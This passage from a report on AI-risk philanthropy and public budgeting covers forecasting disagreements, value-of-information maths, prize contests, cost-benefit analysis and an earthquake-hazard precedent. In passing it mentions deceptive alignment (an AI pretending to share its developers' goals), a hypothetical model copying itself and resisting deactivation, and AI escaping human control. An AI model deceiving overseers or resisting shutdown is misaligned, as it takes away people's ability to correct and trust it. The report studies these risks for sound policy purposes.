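| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | Earlier warning of misuse, and evidence that could change either side's mind | Mostly not |
| Alignment theory | Possible improvements to ordinary AI products | Mostly |
| Advocacy for a slowdown | Fewer accidents, at the price of delayed benefits | Yes |

Cyber defence grants are the easiest to justify without mentioning extinction. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The median LEAP expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Preventing a thousandth of the losses in the slow scenario would save $46 million that year. Banks and software companies already have good reasons to pay for their own protection, so a philanthropist can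 probably do more good by helping small hospitals and local water systems.

Biological defence suits a funder who doubts that AI will advance quickly. LEAP's experts attributed about two-thirds of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow. If progress is slow, a programme that detects outbreaks early would therefore protect against part of the larger share of risk that doesn't come from AI.

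Evaluations test what AI systems can do, and both groups have reasons to want them. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics' highest-ranked cruxes were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI, while the concerned group's were mostly about alignment and research on it. A funder that pays only for alignment research may therefore produce evidence that changes the concerned group's views but not the sceptics'.

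Better measurement could also speed up the development of dangerous AI by giving developers a target. Before launching a programme of such grants, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker asked 30 people about this danger. According to *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, 29 would not have voted to stop the programme, including four who said they had no idea. More than a third felt torn or found the question complicated.

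It is less clear whether both groups would support alignment theory. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument thought it more likely than he did that alignment would be difficult, but they also thought people would probably contain the failures. They might therefore see more value in work on containment, such as monitoring AI systems and limiting their access to other computers, than in theories about systems far more capable than today's. A board looking for common ground should consider containment separately from the rest of alignment research.

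The case for funding advocacy for a slowdown depends most on the disputed probability, because delaying AI could also cause deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes possible gains that include over a million fewer deaths from disease and ten more years of life expectancy. Suppose a slowdown would cause a million deaths by delaying such gains, but would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. It would save 160 million lives in expectation if the risk is 20%, but only 960,000 if the risk is 0.12%, slightly fewer than the million lost to the delay. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether the advocacy does good or harm even if they agreed about everything except the risk.

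### The cost of funding only the common ground

A funder that avoids every contested grant can lose much of the good its money could do. Suppose a dollar of cyber defence does 2 units of good whichever group is right, while a dollar of alignment research does 10 if the specialists are right and 0.5 if the superforecasters are. A board that thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right expects 5.25 units from a dollar of alignment research, so it gives up more than 60% of that by funding cyber defence instead. Alignment research is the better choice whenever the specialists have more than about a 16% chance of being right.

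Grants that both groups support may also need philanthropy less, because governments and companies have their own reasons to prevent cyberattacks and outbreaks. Few of them will pay for research that matters only if very capable AI turns out to be hard to control. With diminishing returns, a board can fund the best shared grants first and then use its estimate of the risk to decide how much to spend on the others. This also prevents the trustee who accepts the fewest grants from vetoing the rest, as they could under a rule of funding only what everyone supports. Robust decision making has a similar aim to that rule, but it allows a grant that does badly under one view if the whole portfolio still meets its targets.

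### What an answer is worth

A funder that can't settle the disagreement now might wait for evidence or pay to get it sooner. Information is worth money to a funder only if some possible answer would change what it does. The gain is

value of an answer = Σ P(answer) × [good done by the best budget given that answer − good done by the present budget given that answer].

In the earlier worked example, funding AI safety was better than funding health whenever the insiders had more than a 1-in-19 chance of being right. The board might wait to see whether METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities by 2030, which the concerned group thought 25% likely and the sceptics 1%. If the board starts out giving the insiders a 50% chance of being right, the finding would raise that chance to 96%, and no finding would lower it to 43%. Both are well above 1 in 19, so the board would fund AI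 safety either way and would gain nothing from learning the answer first.

A board that starts with a 5% weight on the insiders would fund health today. The finding would raise that weight to 57%, and the board would switch to AI safety. The possibility of switching adds about 11% to the good the board now expects from a later budget, if AI safety money is still as useful then. The board can get this benefit without holding any money back, by funding health now and reconsidering in 2030.

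With diminishing returns, even a small change in the estimate shifts some money, so most answers are worth something. In the earlier formula with η = 1, a budget that gives a share x to AI safety does this much good:

a × p × ln x + b × ln(1 − x),

where p is the risk of catastrophe and a and b are constants. The table sets the constants so that a risk of 20% gives AI safety 40% of the money. It applies the formula to three people's beliefs, starting with Yael, the concerned participant from the 2023 study. The other two rows use Rosenberg and colleagues' illustrations of a strong crux, one that is 5% to 10% as informative as hearing from an oracle whether the catastrophe happens. In the second row the event would be good news, and in the third it would be bad news.

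| Risk estimate now | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens / if it doesn't | AI safety share now | Share if it happens / if it doesn't | Value of knowing now, as share of whole budget | Loss from delay that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9% (Yael, METR crux) | 31.5% | 30.5% / 19.4% | 43% | 50% / 39% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 25% (strong crux) | 20% | 6.2% / 29.7% | 45% | 17% / 50% | 2.7% | 5.7% |
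| 1% (strong crux) | 20% | 3.37% / 0.41% | 3% | 10% / 1% | 1.6% | 39% |

A funder with $100 million and Yael's beliefs should therefore pay at most about $600,000 to learn METR's answer today. The last column shows how much usefulness an AI safety dollar can lose while the funder waits for the answer before waiting becomes worse than spending at once. For Yael that is 1.3% in total, and for the person at 25% it is 5.7%, or about 1.5% a year if the answer takes four years. Delay very probably makes the dollar lose more than that. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* lists the "compounding value of early bets" among the lessons of a decade of grantmaking, and a young field needs years to train people.

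Waiting makes much more sense for the sceptic in the last row. Her AI safety programme is small, so she loses little by postponing it, and she would triple its share of her budget if the answer surprised her. This is awkward for boards because the trustees who most want to wait for evidence and the worried colleagues who refuse may both be right by their own estimates.

### Short timelines and staged grants

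If powerful AI comes soon, the reasons for waiting get even weaker. LEAP's panel gave rapid progress by 2030 a weight of about 23%. If that happened, a funder who waited until the end of 2030 would have held back its money during the years when safety work could have done the most good. An answer is also worth less when it can improve fewer annual budgets. One worth $2.7 million a year to a funder is worth $27 million over ten years but only $5.4 million over two.

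The Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts the median date of AGI in the late 2040s, if it comes this century. Many superforecasters therefore presumably expect funders to have several more budgets between 2030 and AGI. That gives them a better case for paying for information than someone who expects AGI in 2029, though that person is more likely to consider the question urgent.

Known cruxes add little to the case for delay because even the best of them were expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest the figure is low because the two sides would probably disagree less already if a single question could be expected to remove most of their disagreement. The researchers have invited readers to propose better cruxes.

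Staged grants let a funder start a project before knowing whether it will work. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and has a 30% chance of producing good worth $30 million. Its expected benefit is $9 million, which is less than its cost, so a funder should turn it down. But if a $2 million pilot would reveal whether the project works, the funder pays the other $8 million only if it does. The expected gain is then 0.3 × (30 − 8) − 2, or $4.6 million.

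Starting with a pilot works best when most of the cost comes late and the pilot produces evidence quickly. It works badly when the grant pays for people who won't move without a secure job, because they may refuse a one-year contract. It also can't help much if the only informative result is whether a catastrophe happens.

Smaller grants can also prepare a field to spend more later. EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, which will make early, fast grants and accept that some will fail. EA Funds expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and wants there to be more organisations that can use it. A funder unsure about the risk could support this preparation without committing to a much larger budget.

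### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Some funders have paid critics to challenge the estimates behind their grants. The largest offer came in September 2022 from the Future Fund, a foundation backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) accepted that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow" might be true, and said that learning this would change how they allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

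The Future Fund published three probability estimates by its head, Nick Beckstead. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved one of them to a stated threshold, and $1.5 million for a larger shift in either of the first two.

| Claim | Estimate | $500,000 thresholds | $1.5 million thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI comes by 2070, loss of control causes extinction or drastically curtails humanity's potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
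| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

These thresholds show how large a change in the risk estimate the funder thought would matter. By that standard, the disagreement with superforecasters was large enough. Good Judgment's superforecasters later gave 6% on a similar question about AGI escaping control, which is below the lower threshold. The tournament's superforecasters gave 1% for extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, though extinction is a narrower event. If a funder gives AI safety 40% of its money when it puts the risk at 15%, then with η = 1 it would give 24% at a risk of 7% and 61% at a risk of 35%.

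The Future Fund's staff were to judge the entries. As a check, Good Judgment would choose a panel of superforecasters, who could recommend a prize of at least $200,000 for an entry the staff had wrongly passed over. Beckstead and colleagues described the panel as a lay jury and admitted that entrants might doubt whether staff who had spent tens of millions on AI would recognise a mistake.

A commenter on the announcement by Beckstead and colleagues objected that the prizes covered only probabilities. The commenter thought it would be very hard to lower the 15% estimate to 1.5%, but that someone might more easily show that solving alignment costs ten times as much as the fund believed, which would cut the value of a grant by the same factor. The rules also left out arguments that the fund was right about AI but should put more money into another cause. Beckstead replied that the fund had started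 with something it could judge fairly cleanly.

FTX filed for bankruptcy before the December deadline, so nobody found out whether the prizes would work. The Future Fund's team resigned, and Beckstead told contestants that they were very unlikely to be paid.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor in 2023, offering $225,000 in prizes for six essays. Contestants wrote about either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. Open Philanthropy (2023) said that two-thirds of the score would depend on how much an essay changed the judges' beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts. The judges were anonymous Open Philanthropy employees, whose estimates of the chance of catastrophe in the second question ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

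The philosopher David Thorstad argued that outsiders should judge the essays. He wrote that a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally put only one or two of its own staff on the panel, and that like-minded groups are prone to reinforce their own errors. Open Philanthropy shared his worry about groupthink but answered that it wanted to improve its own thinking, which an outside judge couldn't easily represent. Both points are fair, because a judge employed by the funder knows best whether an argument persuaded the funder, but not whether it should have. The Future Fund's second panel was a better design, though it could also have published how much each argument moved the outsiders, even if they had no power over the budget.

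*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 entries. Most of the winners argued for lower risk or later AGI. One pointed out that interest rates did not suggest investors expected transformative AI within 30 years. Another estimated that deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals, had less than a 1% chance of arising by default. Open Philanthropy separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for the 2022 tournament and called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

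### What changed in the grants

The contest doesn't appear to have changed the foundation's estimates much. Its organiser said afterwards that the winning essays hadn't collectively changed the judges' views much, and that a contest looking for challenges would naturally reward sceptics. Some worried readers took the list of winners as a sign that the foundation was losing interest in the risk, but its AI safety spending later grew, which suggests otherwise.

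The tournament had a clearer effect on what the foundation funded. In late 2023 Open Philanthropy asked for proposals to build harder tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer instead of just answering questions. It cited the tournament as evidence that people could agree about scores on existing tests and still disagree about the danger. It wanted tests on which a high score would make sceptics more open to the possibility of catastrophe, and a low score would make worried experts less worried for the time being. By July 2024 it had made $25 million in grants for this work.

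Josh Rosenberg, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, has said the tournament partly inspired the programme. He has an interest in saying so, but the foundation's reference to the tournament supports his claim. The superforecasters' low estimates therefore helped bring about a new kind of AI grant. No funder has published evidence that those estimates led it to cut its AI safety budget.

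### Writing the triggers down first

Many AI companies have made if-then commitments. Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* describes these as promises to take specific actions, such as pausing training, if their systems show certain capabilities. A funder could make the same kind of promise about its budget. A funder with Yael's beliefs would write down today that AI safety gets 43% of its money, rising to 50% if METR finds the three abilities and falling to 39% if nobody has found them by the end of 2030.

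This makes it harder for trustees to explain away unwelcome evidence, and helps grantees plan. It can also save a board from arguing about events that wouldn't change anything. For example, the typical participants in the 2023 study expected their estimates of the risk to stay the same if AI solved a famous mathematical problem.

The board should specify which part of the budget each trigger affects. If an AI error shuts down a power grid, the board might add money for incident reporting and infrastructure without raising its estimate of extinction risk. If a model copies itself and resists deactivation during a test, the board has more reason to fund containment and alignment. A finding that society easily contained several serious failures would support moving money away from containment and alignment. It would also be direct evidence about the step in Carlsmith's argument that superforecasters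 doubt most.

A trigger can fail because of how it is worded. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and both groups gave an even chance of this happening by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. A funder that had tied its budget to this wording would have had to ignore an event very similar to the one it meant to respond to. Funders can reduce this problem by naming an independent person to decide unclear cases.

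A trigger can also bias the evidence, because an evaluator that knows alarming findings will double its funding has a reason to produce them. The funder should promise the evaluator the same money whatever it finds, and use the findings to adjust its grants to other organisations. A board should also be free to respond to events it did not list as triggers, provided it records why it is departing from the plan.

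### Whether forecasting deserves the money

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (Abramovitch, 2026) argues that forecasting has had enough opportunity to prove its value and has not done so. Marcus Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, so he was criticizing a field in which he had status. He estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and he finds no decisions that it has clearly improved. Work on other causes has produced concrete results, such as lives saved or hens out of cages. He thinks forecasting survives because it is part of the community's culture, and because correcting a forecast from 57% to 53% feels like useful work.

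Rosenberg replied under Abramovitch's post and disclosed that he runs an institute that depends on such funding. He listed work for AI companies on when to release more capable systems, for US national security officials, and for Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. He said most of the details were confidential, though his funders had seen them. His main public example was the $25 million benchmark programme. He thought the institute should be compared with think tanks and other producers of public information, whose effects are hard to trace.

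Abramovitch answered that it is hard to persuade people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it. That is a reason to discount Rosenberg's judgement of the benefits, but it isn't evidence that the confidential cases are weak. Outsiders can't check those cases, though, so Rosenberg's reply shouldn't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust the institute or its funders.

Another commenter noticed that the defence was almost entirely about AI, and concluded that the institute should compete with other AI safety grantees for funding. Rosenberg broadly agreed, and conceded that typical experts and superforecasters often underestimate AI progress and that it would be more useful to identify the people who don't. One critic worried that the institute's advice might have made AI companies' policies worse, because superforecasters think extinction is so unlikely. Rosenberg said that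 the advice had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists tend to agree.

The head of the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, corrected Abramovitch's claim that the centre had received millions in grants. He agreed that forecasting had received too much money overall, but said that funders had wasted most of it on platforms and research and had neglected work that helps institutions use forecasts. In the discussion of Abramovitch's post on another forum, an AI forecaster said he preferred detailed scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, to combined estimates from people who had each spent little time on a question. He expected the combined estimates to become more useful as AGI approaches, because forecasters will have better trends to extrapolate.

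Coefficient Giving announced on 25 February 2026, in a notice on its *Request for Proposals* for AI-assisted forecasting, that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer projects than planned. It still uses forecasting internally. Sempere (2026), in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, observes that prediction markets have struggled to connect with real decisions. He has no obvious motive to say so, since his own newsletter lost a grant because of the closure.

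The earlier calculation can be scaled up to give a rough estimate for the whole AI safety field, which Manifund expects to receive $1.85 billion in 2026. If every donor had Yael's beliefs and split its money as she would, learning METR's answer now would be worth about $25 million. That could pay for a lot of forecasting. But a forecast is only partial evidence about the answer, and it has no value to a donor who would spend the same amount whatever the forecast was. Abramovitch's strongest point is therefore that few funders can name a grant they would have made differently.

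AI models may soon make forecasts much less expensive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the best models now roughly match superforecasters on its test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024, so the models were compared with an old result. Even if the models are as good, their record is on questions that resolve soon, which is no reason to trust them more than superforecasters about extinction by 2100. But they could cheaply forecast hundreds of possible cruxes and combinations of them, which human participants in 2023 found tedious or too time-consuming.

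Before commissioning a forecast, a funder can check whether it is worth the money by writing down the budget it would adopt without the forecast and the results that would change that budget. If no plausible result would change it, the funder should spend the money on something else.

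## What changes when the funder is a government

A foundation can adopt the AI risk specialists' estimate of the risk, and its trustees answer to very few people if doing so was a mistake. A government spends money taken from people who may never have heard of the specialists or the forecasters and might disagree with both, so it needs a reason for its budget that those people could accept. It is also responsible for the whole population, including patients who would gain from faster medical research, so it can't specialise in one cause and leave the rest to other funders.

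Unlike foundations, governments can also require companies to test AI systems or delay a release. A bad rule can cost companies and their customers far more than a bad grant wastes. US executive orders have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations since the Reagan administration, and courts have struck down rules that ignored the results. An agency that wants to regulate AI because of catastrophic risk may therefore have to state how likely a catastrophe is, which a foundation could leave unstated.

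### A case that doesn't depend on future generations

The argument that extinction would prevent trillions of future lives is a poor basis for policy in a democracy. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that it could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, which voters wouldn't tolerate. They propose that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and argue that this method already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

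US agencies put a price on safety with the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation used that figure for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Shulman and Thornley list measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume the measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. The benefits exceed the cost even on these deliberately harsh assumptions, and the measures would break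 even if they lowered the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion package that Shulman and Thornley itemise, so the package as a whole could pass even if the AI part failed.

The assumed benefit, a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk, also depends on a high estimate of the danger. That estimate comes from figures by the philosopher Toby Ord, which imply a 1.85% chance per decade of a catastrophe that kills five billion people, so the measures would have to remove about a twentieth of the risk. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 9% chance that more than a tenth of humanity would die. Their estimate for five billion deaths presumably lies between the two. Spread evenly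 over the century, that range is 0.13% to 1.2% per decade, so the same measures would have to remove between 8% and nearly 80% of the risk.

### The same test at 0.38%

A government that doubts the AI risk specialists can repeat the calculation for AI alone, using the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. For 330 million Americans, that means 1.25 million expected deaths. At $11.8 million per life, preventing all of them would be worth $14.8 trillion, so a programme that removed one thousandth of the risk would be worth $14.8 billion before discounting.

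Discounting matters a lot here because the superforecasters expected most of the danger to come late in the century. They put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 0.03%, which leaves 0.35% for the next fifty years. The AI experts gave 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. The table assumes that extinction would come in 2040 on average if it came before 2050, and in 2075 if it came later.

| Yearly discount rate | Value of removing a thousandth of the risk, superforecasters | Same, AI experts | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove to break even, superforecasters |
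|---|---|---|---|
| None | $14.8 billion | $117 billion | 1 in 14,800 |
| 2% | $6.1 billion | $61 billion | 1 in 6,100 |
| 3% | $4.0 billion | $46 billion | 1 in 4,000 |
| 7% | $0.9 billion | $19 billion | 1 in 950 |

US agencies have used discount rates from 2% to 7%. A higher rate widens the disagreement because it reduces the value more for the superforecasters, who expect the danger later. The value based on the AI experts' forecasts is eight times the value based on the superforecasters' without discounting, and about twenty times at 7%.

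At a 7% discount rate, with lives valued at only $7 million, spending $1 billion would have to remove at least 1/560 of the risk to be worth the cost. Sempere's guesses about past work give some idea of whether that is realistic. If those guesses apply to a world with a 20% risk, $1 billion removes 1/54 of the risk at his median and 1/2,500 at his most pessimistic. At the most pessimistic figure, the spending would be worth the cost at a 3% discount rate but not at 7%.

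A research budget of $1 billion is therefore fairly easy to defend even at the superforecasters' estimate, as long as the research does some good. The disagreement matters much more for expensive regulation. At a 3% discount rate, a rule that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth $40 billion on the superforecasters' figures and about $460 billion on the AI experts'. If the rule cost the economy $100 billion by delaying useful products, the government would have to decide which group to believe.

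Public spending has been far below these amounts. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year, and cite a $20 million grant programme at the US National Science Foundation in 2023. Both figures are too old for a 2026 budget and exclude recent work by bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Even at a 7% discount rate, a $20 million programme would break even on the superforecasters' estimate if it reduced the risk by one part in 47,000.

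### Objections to the calculation

The most obvious objection is that the value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks, for example from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. Applying it to the death of every American gives $3.9 quadrillion, which is more than a hundred times what the country produces in a year and more than anyone could pay. The method is more reasonable for a small change in a small risk. Removing a thousandth of a 0.38% risk lowers each person's chance of death by about 1 in 263,000. The undiscounted value of that reduction, $14.8 billion, comes to $45 per American, or $12 at a 3% discount rate.

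A politician could ask voters to pay that price, but surveys would be a poor way to find out whether they accept it. The public's estimates of this risk depend heavily on the format of the question, and their willingness to pay could easily be just as unstable.

Health services also put a much lower price on a year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley calculate that their package would be worth $412 billion at $100,000 per healthy year, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, a threshold that US medical researchers often cite, the package as a whole would cost more than it is worth on the same assumptions. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends a range of £20,000 to £30,000. Shulman and Thornley reply that these thresholds have no principled basis and haven't kept up with inflation. They may be right, but a government that refuses to buy a cancer drug at £50,000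 per healthy year would have to explain why it pays more than that to prevent a disaster that might not happen.

The estimate of how much the spending would reduce the risk has the weakest support. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the assumption clear but gives no evidence for it, and an official who likes a programme can always choose a fraction high enough to justify the spending. The agency would do better to publish the break-even fraction and ask outside reviewers whether the programme could plausibly reach it.

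A programme can also pass the test and still be a worse use of money than something else. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. The world has had about one pandemic that bad per century, which is firmer evidence of risk than any forecast about AI.

Other omissions make the calculation too conservative. It counts only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population, and it ignores disasters short of extinction. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 2.13%. If Americans died at the same rate as everyone else, including deaths from non-extinction disasters would raise the expected American toll by at least 46%.

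Governments may also count what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. When the US Department of Justice assessed a rule on disabled access, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible. Shulman and Thornley suggest the same approach for refuges that would help a few survivors rebuild. Concern for future generations would then affect the budget only as far as living citizens share it.

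### Two earthquake studies of the same reactors

An agency can't use cost-benefit analysis to choose between experts' probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced that problem in the 1980s, when it needed to know how likely strong earthquakes were at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Large earthquakes are so rare there that experts had to extrapolate from very little data.

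The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for one study, and a group of plant owners commissioned another through the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). The NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) describes how their methods differed. Livermore sent its experts written questionnaires and gave them whatever data they asked for. It kept them anonymous, held no workshops, and did not encourage them to discuss their answers with each other. EPRI gave everyone the same database, put a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist on each team, and held workshops on competing hypotheses.

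The two studies covered 56 of the same sites. According to *Imperfect science* (1997), their median estimates generally agreed. But Livermore's means were consistently higher for ground motions with a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, which usually contribute most to the risk of an accident at a plant.

One cause was that Livermore's experts had treated two numbers as unrelated, though together they describe how often earthquakes of different sizes occur. Another was that one of the five experts on ground motion gave answers far outside the range of the other four, which had a large effect on the mean. Livermore later built a combined model that limited the influence of outliers, but the two studies still disagreed. Livermore also questioned its experts again, and Sobel (1994) presents the updated estimates for 69 plant sites.

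From 1991, without waiting for the scientists to agree, the NRC had existing plants examined to make sure they could withstand the revised hazard estimates. In 1993 the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) began work on the dispute itself. The NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI funded the committee, so both sides were paying for it.

### Describing a disagreement instead of settling it

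Some sponsors had wanted the committee to resolve the differences between the studies. The committee decided not to work out which study was correct, because it thought a better method for future studies would be more useful (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*). A shorter account, *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), concludes that such studies usually differ because of how the teams worked, not because of the science.

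The SSHAC procedure asks experts to agree on a probability distribution that fairly represents what the informed scientific community thinks about earthquakes, even if they disagree about earthquakes themselves. This is often possible even for people who will never accept each other's models, because they only have to agree on a description of their disagreement. The distribution should show what the committee called the centre, body and range of the community's interpretations: which values experts favour, how opinion spreads around them, and how far the defensible extremes reach.

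The procedure also separates roles that earlier studies had confused. A proponent argues for one model, while an evaluator judges all the models, including any of their own. A small team called the technical facilitator/integrator runs the discussions, combines the results and takes responsibility for the outcome. In a later study of earthquake hazard at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, the organisers handed out hats labelled with the roles.

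Evaluators meet repeatedly in workshops, and a listener must be able to explain an argument back to the person who made it. Each evaluator first gives their own distribution and then estimates the whole community's. The committee thought this much interaction would usually justify weighting the evaluators equally, since they would end up with the same data and a similar understanding of it.

The committee has a clever rule for outliers, which lets the facilitator weight an opinion by the share of specialists who would hold it. One earlier study included an expert who was certain that earthquakes at the very top of the intensity scale would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives that opinion 20%. If the panel agrees that only one in a hundred earthquake specialists would share it, the facilitator can give it 1% without declaring it wrong.

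According to a National Academies panel, the committee's most important message was that careful choice of experts and skilful facilitation improve the results. The NRC later recommended the procedure for new earthquake models, and other teams have applied it to volcanic hazards.

### What would carry over to AI

Budnitz and colleagues believe their principles apply equally well to subjects like climate change. The separation of roles would be easy to adopt for AI. Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration stated and defended their own probabilities. A public panel could also ask each expert what distribution of estimates a well-informed community would hold. Some might find this hard, because the tournament participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was.

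Deciding who belongs to the community is harder. An estimate of 20% for existential catastrophe is unusual among the tournament's superforecasters and slightly low among AI safety leaders, so either side could use the outlier rule to dismiss the other. Budnitz and colleagues define an informed person as someone with technical training and deep knowledge of the specific issue. Most of the 2022 superforecasters would not meet that definition, and neither would many machine-learning researchers who know little about AI safety. A government that applied it strictly would mostly be asking insiders. It would do better to publish each group's distribution and openly defend the weight it gives to each.

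Earthquake specialists can also check parts of their models against smaller earthquakes, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. An accurate summary of expert opinion can still mislead if the experts are wrong, and nearly every group of forecasters has underestimated AI's recent progress.

Speed is another problem. The study of volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain took about two and a half years. A study of AI risk that took as long and finished now would have started in mid-2024, a year before AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Later panels there, with four or five experts and a narrower set of questions, took about a year each. A government could repeat a study of that size every year or two.

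In the meantime, the NRC checked whether existing plants could withstand the revised estimates, which is much cheaper than shutting them all down. This is probably the most useful precedent. A government could similarly test whether its emergency plans and the controls at AI companies would hold if the insiders were right, without first deciding whether they are.

### Recording the evidence on each side

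A government could also ask experts how much evidence their probabilities are based on. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

The answers give three numbers that add up to one: C for certainty in catastrophe, N for certainty in no catastrophe, and I for ignorance. Two measures follow from them:

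belief = C

plausibility = 1 − N = C + I.

Suppose someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. The belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one of the six sides is known to have one. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might all have stars. A person who guesses from the visible sides alone would put the probability at 1/3, which is C / (C + N).

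Lohn applies this to the 2023 study, where the sceptics began at about 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%.

| Group | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | C / (C + N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

These answers are hypothetical, because nobody asked the participants the extra questions. If the participants had given these answers, both groups would see equally little evidence for a catastrophe and would disagree only about how much evidence there is against one. A funder could then pay for research on whether society's safeguards work, instead of another report on how AI might fail.

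The measures are much less useful for setting a budget. Cost-benefit analysis requires a single probability, which can be calculated from the three numbers in more than one way. Lohn's formula leaves ignorance out. Splitting it equally between the two outcomes instead gives 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the concerned group, so the sceptics' figure rises 250-fold even though their evidence has not changed.

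Combining experts' answers raises the same difficulty. In another of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined belief falls to 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn accepts that different methods can give strange and varied results, and that people may be worse at estimating belief than probability because they have had less practice. The two questions are worth including in an expert survey because they are easy to add, but an agency shouldn't put the answers through a formula and treat the result as its estimate of the risk.

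### What national security officials expect

The people in government who would use such estimates have their own views. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security specialists between April and July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years.

The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Their estimates of mass death were much lower. About a quarter gave at least a 10% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill more than ten million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within fifty years below 1%. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument answered similarly. The 33% is hard to interpret, though, because "outside human control" could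 mean anything from one runaway program to a global takeover.

Respondents also said how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%, while 12% would accept 20% or more. Only 56 people both answered this question and estimated the risk. Of these, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. That figure includes 16% whose two answers fell in the same range, so 45% clearly thought the risk was too high.

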